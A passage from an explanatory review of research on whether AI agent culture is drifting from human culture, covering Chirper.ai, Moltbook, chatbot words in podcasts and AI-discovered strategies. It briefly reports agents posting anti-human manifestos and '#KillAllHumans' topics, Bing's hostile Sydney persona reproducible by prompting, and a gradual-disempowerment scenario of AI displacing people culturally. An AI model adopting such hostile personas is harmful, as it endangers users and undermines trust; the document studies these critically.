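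Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false statement:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false statements and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose both rates are 20%. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, as mixing model families did in one test, reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces them to 6.8%. In the experiments, which used 15 open models, mixing helped even less than in this example. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing a more accurate partner model can therefore reduce shared errors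 more than choosing a less similar one.

No method of choosing among models can help with a question that all of them get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that this limit mattered in open-ended mathematics and code but hardly at all in multiple-choice tests. For the same science questions, it mattered when the models could not see the options and hardly mattered when they could. With 67 models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to be right by luck.

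Differences between models seem more useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that specialised in a task. The larger model gained more if the two models had made different mistakes before training, although this link weakened considerably when the researchers controlled for the difference in the models' accuracy.

Asking models for variety only partly works. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

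## Whether machine and human culture are moving apart

Even if nearly all models answer "oak" when asked for a tree, they could still be getting closer to people over time, or further away. The direction depends partly on what researchers measure.

### Five kinds of distance

Suppose people greet each other with "hello" 70% of the time and "hi" 30% of the time, and a population of agents does the reverse. The two populations differ by 40 percentage points in how often they use each greeting. But if newcomers to both copy greetings in proportion to how often they hear them, the greetings in both populations change by the same rules, much as the wiki agents' usernames and human first names fit the same copying model. People can also understand and learn both greetings, so the populations do not differ by that measure.

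A fourth measure is network structure, meaning who addresses whom and who answers. For example, agents might greet many strangers and never get a reply. A fifth is the values each population expresses, which can differ even if both populations use each word at the same rate.

Machine and human culture can change by the same rules even when the content has little to do with everyday human life. Eichhorn and colleagues varied how many hidden functions their five agents had in common and how many test points each agent could request. The agents that learned from one another posted more messages when they had more functions in common, and fewest when they had the most test points. Theories of human social learning predict both results. This similarity may not come from human culture, though, since any sensible learner would rely more on others when it has little data of its own and their data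 are relevant.

### Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network similar to X on which every account is a language model. Each account, called a Chirper, starts with a backstory, a short description of its personality. It chooses its own actions, such as posting or following, and keeps a memory of them. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 Chirpers from April 2023 to May 2024.

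Like people, Chirpers tended to follow accounts that already resembled them, and they followed each other back about as often as people do on human networks. Other measures differed. The table uses assortativity, which is 1 if accounts follow only their own kind and 0 if kind makes no difference.

| Measure | Chirper.ai | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Assortativity by toxic posting (at least one toxic post) | 0.06 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
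| Assortativity by toxic posting (at least four toxic posts, or none) | 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| Assortativity by political leaning | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Political polarisation score | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.42 |

Politics affected whom Chirpers followed much less than it affects whom people follow, yet the Chirpers' polarisation score was about twice as high. Hashemi and Macy identified 7,185 liberal-leaning and 943 conservative-leaning Chirpers. They included only Chirpers with a clear political leaning, which may have raised the score. The human figures come from other studies.

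Hashemi and Macy call some topics completely novel, including "#AIRights", "Simulation Theory" and "#KillAllHumans". These topics had little to do with the Chirpers' backstories, but they are not new to human culture. People have long written stories about murderous robots and argued about whether the world is a simulation.

Hashemi and Macy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 100 posts from each day and found that Chirpers' posts became easier to recognise as machine-written over time. They suggest that contact with other Chirpers reinforced a machine style. This is close to divergence as defined here, but the cause is uncertain. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), another study of the site, reports that Chirpers ran on a pool of different models, so a change in that pool could have had the same effect.

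The same uncertainty affects Hashemi and Macy's evidence that Chirpers influenced one another. The similarity between connected Chirpers grew about sixfold in a year, even among those without a backstory. But if all Chirpers were drifting towards one machine style, connected pairs would become more alike without influencing each other. Hashemi and Macy acknowledge that their study cannot establish causes.

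### Moltbook and human forums

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum for AI agents only. It works like Reddit, with posts, nested comments, votes and topic forums called submolts. The agents run on a program called OpenClaw. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) explains that OpenClaw keeps an agent's character and memory in text files, which the agent reads whenever it wakes and can edit.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents from the site's first eight months. Much as on human sites, most posts got little attention and a few got a great deal. The rate at which a discussion grew was roughly inversely proportional to the post's age, as earlier researchers had found on Twitter.

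A discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook, where upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia tested four explanations for the difference, including a rise in downvotes and the standing of the author, and rejected them all.

Human and agent forums can also differ even where they share a pattern. On both, discussions that are deep for their size tend to be narrow. But on Moltbook, an agent forum, a discussion with ten times as many comments is only about 1.3 times as deep and about 13 times as wide. Agents there mostly reply to the original post, and long exchanges are rare.

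The similarities in how attention is distributed are weak evidence that the two cultures are close, because, according to the paper, such patterns also appear in biological networks and financial markets. They describe how attention accumulates, whatever the posts are about.

In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) also compared forum topics on Moltbook and Reddit. They used six months of data from each site, starting when users could first create their own forums (2008 for Reddit). They converted post titles and forum names into embeddings and measured the distances between them.

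| Measure | Moltbook | Reddit in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between forums | 0.615 | 0.662 |
| Distance between a forum's name and its content | 0.552 | 0.461 |
| Similarity of forums with many users in common | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Similarity of forums grouped at random | 0.347 | 0.344 |

Moltbook's forums differed less from one another than Reddit's did, and they matched their names less well. On Reddit, forums that shared many users also had similar topics, while on Moltbook such forums were only slightly more similar than random groups. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a forum that matched their profile during the site's first 40 days.

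Two of the differences grew over the six months. Posts in Moltbook's forums drifted further from the topics the forums were named for, and the forums became more alike towards the end, while Reddit's stayed fairly stable. The gap in a third measure, the variety of posts within a forum, narrowed towards the end. This comparison is some of the best evidence of divergence because it has a human baseline and measurements at many dates. But Reddit was growing in 2008, whereas the number of agents active on Moltbook each week fell by more than 90% after its launch. A human forum that lost most of its regulars might also drift off topic, so a declining human site would be a fairer comparison.

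Replies are rarer on Moltbook than on human forums. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that in the first month, only 2.9% of pairs of agents who interacted commented on each other's posts, and about two-thirds of posts received no comments. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compares Moltbook with PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board. Agents gossiped to share information and discuss norms, but there was less sign of the back-and-forth in which people work out a judgement of someone together.

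### Do the agents on Moltbook learn from one another?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents on Moltbook adapted to the reactions they received. They took a batch of each agent's posts, picked out the most and least popular, and checked whether the agent's next batch moved towards the popular ones. On average it did not, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes. Agents' later posts also did not become more like the posts they had commented on. No agent stayed influential for long.

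Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 submolts over the first 100 days and found that their vocabularies grew apart even though long-standing agents hardly changed. Newcomers tended to post in submolts whose language they already matched, and agents that fitted in stayed longer. In the terms of cultural evolution, this is selection without much transmission. The researchers measured the difference between two submolts as

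JSD = H(pooled words) − average of H(words in each submolt)

where H is entropy, a measure of variety. The result is 0 if both submolts use every word equally often and rises as their vocabularies separate. The average across all pairs rose from 0.39 to 0.52. Some of that rise may be due to chance, because posting declined after the launch and small samples of words differ more than large ones. It also measures only the distance between groups of machines, not their distance from people.

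These findings seem to conflict with those from the German wikis, where agents readily copied the words in front of them, possibly because the wiki study compared an agent's words with the page it was editing, while Li, Li and Zhou looked for a lasting change in later posts. An agent can adopt a thread's vocabulary while replying and lose it when the context ends, unless it saves something to its memory file. The wiki agents also needed the page to answer their test questions, while agents on Moltbook usually have no such reason to read closely.

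If agents on Moltbook seldom learn from one another, the site's differences from Reddit come mostly from the models, the software and the owners' instructions. An update to any of these could increase or reduce the differences within days.

### People behind the accounts

A more basic problem is that people wrote or prompted some of the posts. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents. According to the news site 404 Media, a security flaw also let anyone post as any agent.

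*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much people intervened. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a regular schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% that scored above 1 as influenced by people, and the rest as unclear.

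In its first days, Moltbook became famous for agents that founded a religion, discussed their own consciousness and issued manifestos against humanity. Li traced six such phenomena and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts that showed signs of human involvement, and the site's design had encouraged a fifth. People posing as agents, or prompting them, may therefore have made machine culture look stranger than it was.

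The method is rough. To validate it, Li used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents back in. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But the shutdown itself could make an account look irregular. An agent with nine four-hour intervals and one of 48 hours would have an irregularity score of about 1.6, unless the calculation left out the gap. Promotional wording and other possible signs of human prompting did not correlate with timing, so they do not further support the method.

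De Marzo, Marin and Garcia reply that there are far too many posts for people to have directed most of them individually. This argument is convincing for the site-wide statistics, which cover millions of posts, but less so for a study of values or beliefs, because owners can influence everything an agent writes through its initial instructions.

### Reasons to expect machines to move away

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* identifies differences in how people and machines search as one source of divergence. People can plan only a few steps ahead and tend to avoid early losses. Machines can try vastly more possibilities, so they may settle on strategies that people would rarely consider. The paper also warns that models trained on one another's outputs could pass on useful strategies that people cannot understand, "potentially leading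 to a bifurcation of human and machine cultures".

The argument that machine and human culture are moving apart is strongest for systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself. It is weaker for language models, which start from what people have written. Human players have also learned from Go programs, so a program's unexpected strategies can become part of human culture.

Han and colleagues point to differences in how people and machines form judgements, including the role of experience, motivation and causal reasoning. People learn what "hot" means partly by touching things, whereas a text-only model learns it from descriptions. Lewis adds that an agent has no single body for its words to refer to, since its files may be on one computer while its model runs in several data centres. One Moltbook agent coined the pronoun "rek~mi" for an "I" assembled from a summary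 of an earlier self.

Lewis found agents giving old human ideas new uses. Islamic scholars have long judged reports about the Prophet Muhammad by the chain of people who passed them on, and agents adapted this method to check whether a memory or a downloaded skill was trustworthy. Agents also used the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship stays the same after every plank has been replaced, as a practical way to think about continuity between runs. These agents would seem close to people if we counted their cultural references, but less so if we compared how they use them. But people also reuse ideas in this way, as when programmers named a kind of malicious software after the Trojan horse. The evidence comes from case studies of three agents, so it doesn't show how common such reuse is.

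Different processes can also lead to the same behaviour, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. In the experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues, the agents had no bodies and kept nothing after the run, yet they shared information under the conditions that theories about humans predict.

Fast turnover is another argument for divergence. If each agent runs for two hours, about 110,000 agents can run one after another in a human generation of 25 years. A small bias that acts at every handover would have far more chances to accumulate. But each new agent starts from the same weights, so anything earlier agents did not write down is lost, and fast turnover matters most where records persist.

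### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that culture has stayed compatible with human interests because, until now, every cultural variant has needed people to spread it. Recipes and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they help the communities that use them. Harmful ideas spread too, but those that severely damage a community tend to disappear when that community fails. Even with the printing press and the video camera, people still had to do the reading, watching and imitating.

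Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could eventually replace people in creating, spreading and selecting culture. Variants that are easy for machines to understand and pass on would then gain an advantage, whether or not they benefit people. Culture would also change faster, leaving people less time to develop resistance to harmful ideas.

An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

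In the milder of their two scenarios, human-oriented culture flourishes but loses influence. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and a wider reach than before, though the cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the more extreme scenario, people can neither understand nor benefit from most new culture.

Sydney is weaker evidence for this argument than it first appears. People did much of the selecting, since they spread the conversations with Sydney that they found entertaining or alarming. Companies then usually adjusted their chatbots to suppress the behaviour. Sydney may also be easy for models to imitate because fiction is full of unstable computers.

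*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will improve without interruption. This objection applies more to the extreme outcome than to the mechanism, because AI systems already write and rank text. The mechanism is still limited by how often people, rather than AI systems, choose the text.

### What holds machines close to people

Human training text is the most obvious influence keeping machine culture close to human culture. Lewis stresses that even the agents' most unusual ideas draw on human culture, through either the model's weights or an owner's prompts. However, human text does not influence the names agents give to tools that only they use.

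Human text also represents some people much better than others. In USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, the psychology researcher Yalda Daryani says that chatbots mostly reflect people who are Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. They give more weight to individual freedom and fairness, and less to tradition, authority and community. Machine values could therefore be close to one group's values and far from another's. A model might also move towards the human average by matching its main users more closely, even while it moves further from everyone else.

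People also decide what agents work on. An agent that books flights has to use the names of real cities, and its user will notice if it invents them. This check is weaker when agents write to each other, because users usually see only the final result. In the towns of Emergence World, agents had few human readers and wrote many messages that the researchers could not understand.

The third influence is human selection. People choose which models to use, and they give the training feedback that Han and colleagues treat as cultural selection. But users can reject only what they notice, and developers increasingly let models grade other models. Even explicit human guidance may have little effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook ignored general advice such as "stay on topic" until the site made it a step in the checklist they follow.

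### Chatbot words in human speech

Human culture is changing at the same time as machines. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied words that ChatGPT used more than people did, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". An increase in these words in writing might only reflect people pasting in ChatGPT's text, so the researchers looked for them in speech. They searched 824,634 podcast episodes, using a classifier to pick out unscripted conversation.

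Researchers used a synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. The control was a weighted mixture of other words whose combined use matched that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The comparison assumes that ChatGPT did not change the use of those other words much.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Its use rose by about 30% in business and education podcasts, though not significantly in education, and fell by 7% in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts.

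Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then dropped to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts. By then, people had begun to recognise the word as a sign of chatbot writing, and some may have avoided it as a result. The decline also coincided with the free release of GPT-4o. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their expected levels.

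The podcast data don't show which speakers used ChatGPT, and a speaker could have picked up "delve" from another person or from a chatbot-written article. An experiment with 496 people tested whether using a chatbot directly influences word choice. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The chatbot must have caused the difference, because the word each person encountered was chosen at random. However, the experiment lasted only minutes, and it shows a change in preference rather than the learning of a new word, since most people already know both "mug" and "cup".

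### A strategy that outlasted the machines

The experiment on AI-discovered strategies tested whether people would keep a strategy they would have been very unlikely to find themselves. Participants made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points with each move. Taking the best immediate reward each time earned at most 2,000 points. A player could earn up to 2,650 by first accepting three losses of 50 to reach a part of the network where each move was worth 400.

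In half of the 30 populations, three players in the first generation were machines. The machines learned by trial and error on 1,000 networks, in about the time people needed to work through six. Each participant in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

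In the human-only populations, one of 600 participants discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that started with machines, 90% of the first learners chose to copy a machine, apparently because of its score. Although all the later players were human, nine of these 15 populations kept the strategy in every generation, and the other six lost it.

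Participants both copied the strategy and understood it. They applied it to networks they had never seen, and between 30% and 50% in each generation described it in writing. The final generation still scored 229 points more than its counterpart in the human-only populations, four generations after machines last took part.

These results depend on conditions the researchers chose carefully. The strategy was hard for people to discover but easy to learn, and the scores made its advantage obvious. Pilot versions failed when the strategy was too easy or too complicated. In the team's simulations, strategies also died out when they were hard to pass on or when success was hard to recognise. Much of culture has no clear score, so people have no comparable reason to prefer, for example, "delve" to "explore". The machines were also not language models and had not learned from human text. The experiment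 therefore shows that people can keep a machine's discovery, but not how often chatbots produce discoveries worth keeping.

### When human data contain machine habits

The distance between machine and human culture can shrink without machines becoming more human, if people adopt machine habits. Suppose machines use a phrase in 60% of suitable places and people use it in 20%, and some years later the figures are 50% and 40%. The gap has fallen from 40 points to 10, and 20 of those 30 points came from people adopting the machine habit.

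This also changes what the next model learns. Suppose a developer removes every machine-written sentence from its training data. The remaining human text now contains the phrase in 40% of suitable places instead of 20%. Software that detects machine text cannot correct this, because people wrote those sentences.

In the USC Dornsife article, the psychologist Morteza Dehghani describes this loop, in which chatbot outputs become part of people's shared knowledge, which then helps train the next generation of AI. A value preference common among one group of early users could spread through a chatbot to other groups, whose writing would then seem to confirm it. The evidence for each step is uneven. Yakura and colleagues show that chatbot words reach human speech, but nobody has followed a word from one model into ordinary speech and then into a later model.

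People can also react against machine habits. The word "delve" rose and then fell below its expected level in podcasts, while OpenAI's GPT-5 favoured it much less than earlier models had. A model trained on recent podcasts might use "delve" less than people did before ChatGPT, because the human reaction against the word would also be in its training data.

To separate these influences, researchers need a human baseline that machines have not affected. Recordings from before November 2022 provide one, but they become less useful as people change for other reasons. Groups that seldom use chatbots could serve as a current baseline, though they may differ from heavy users in many other ways and can still pick up chatbot words from friends. A stronger test would follow the same speakers over time, record which models they use, and track their use of each new model's characteristic words from the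 day of its release.
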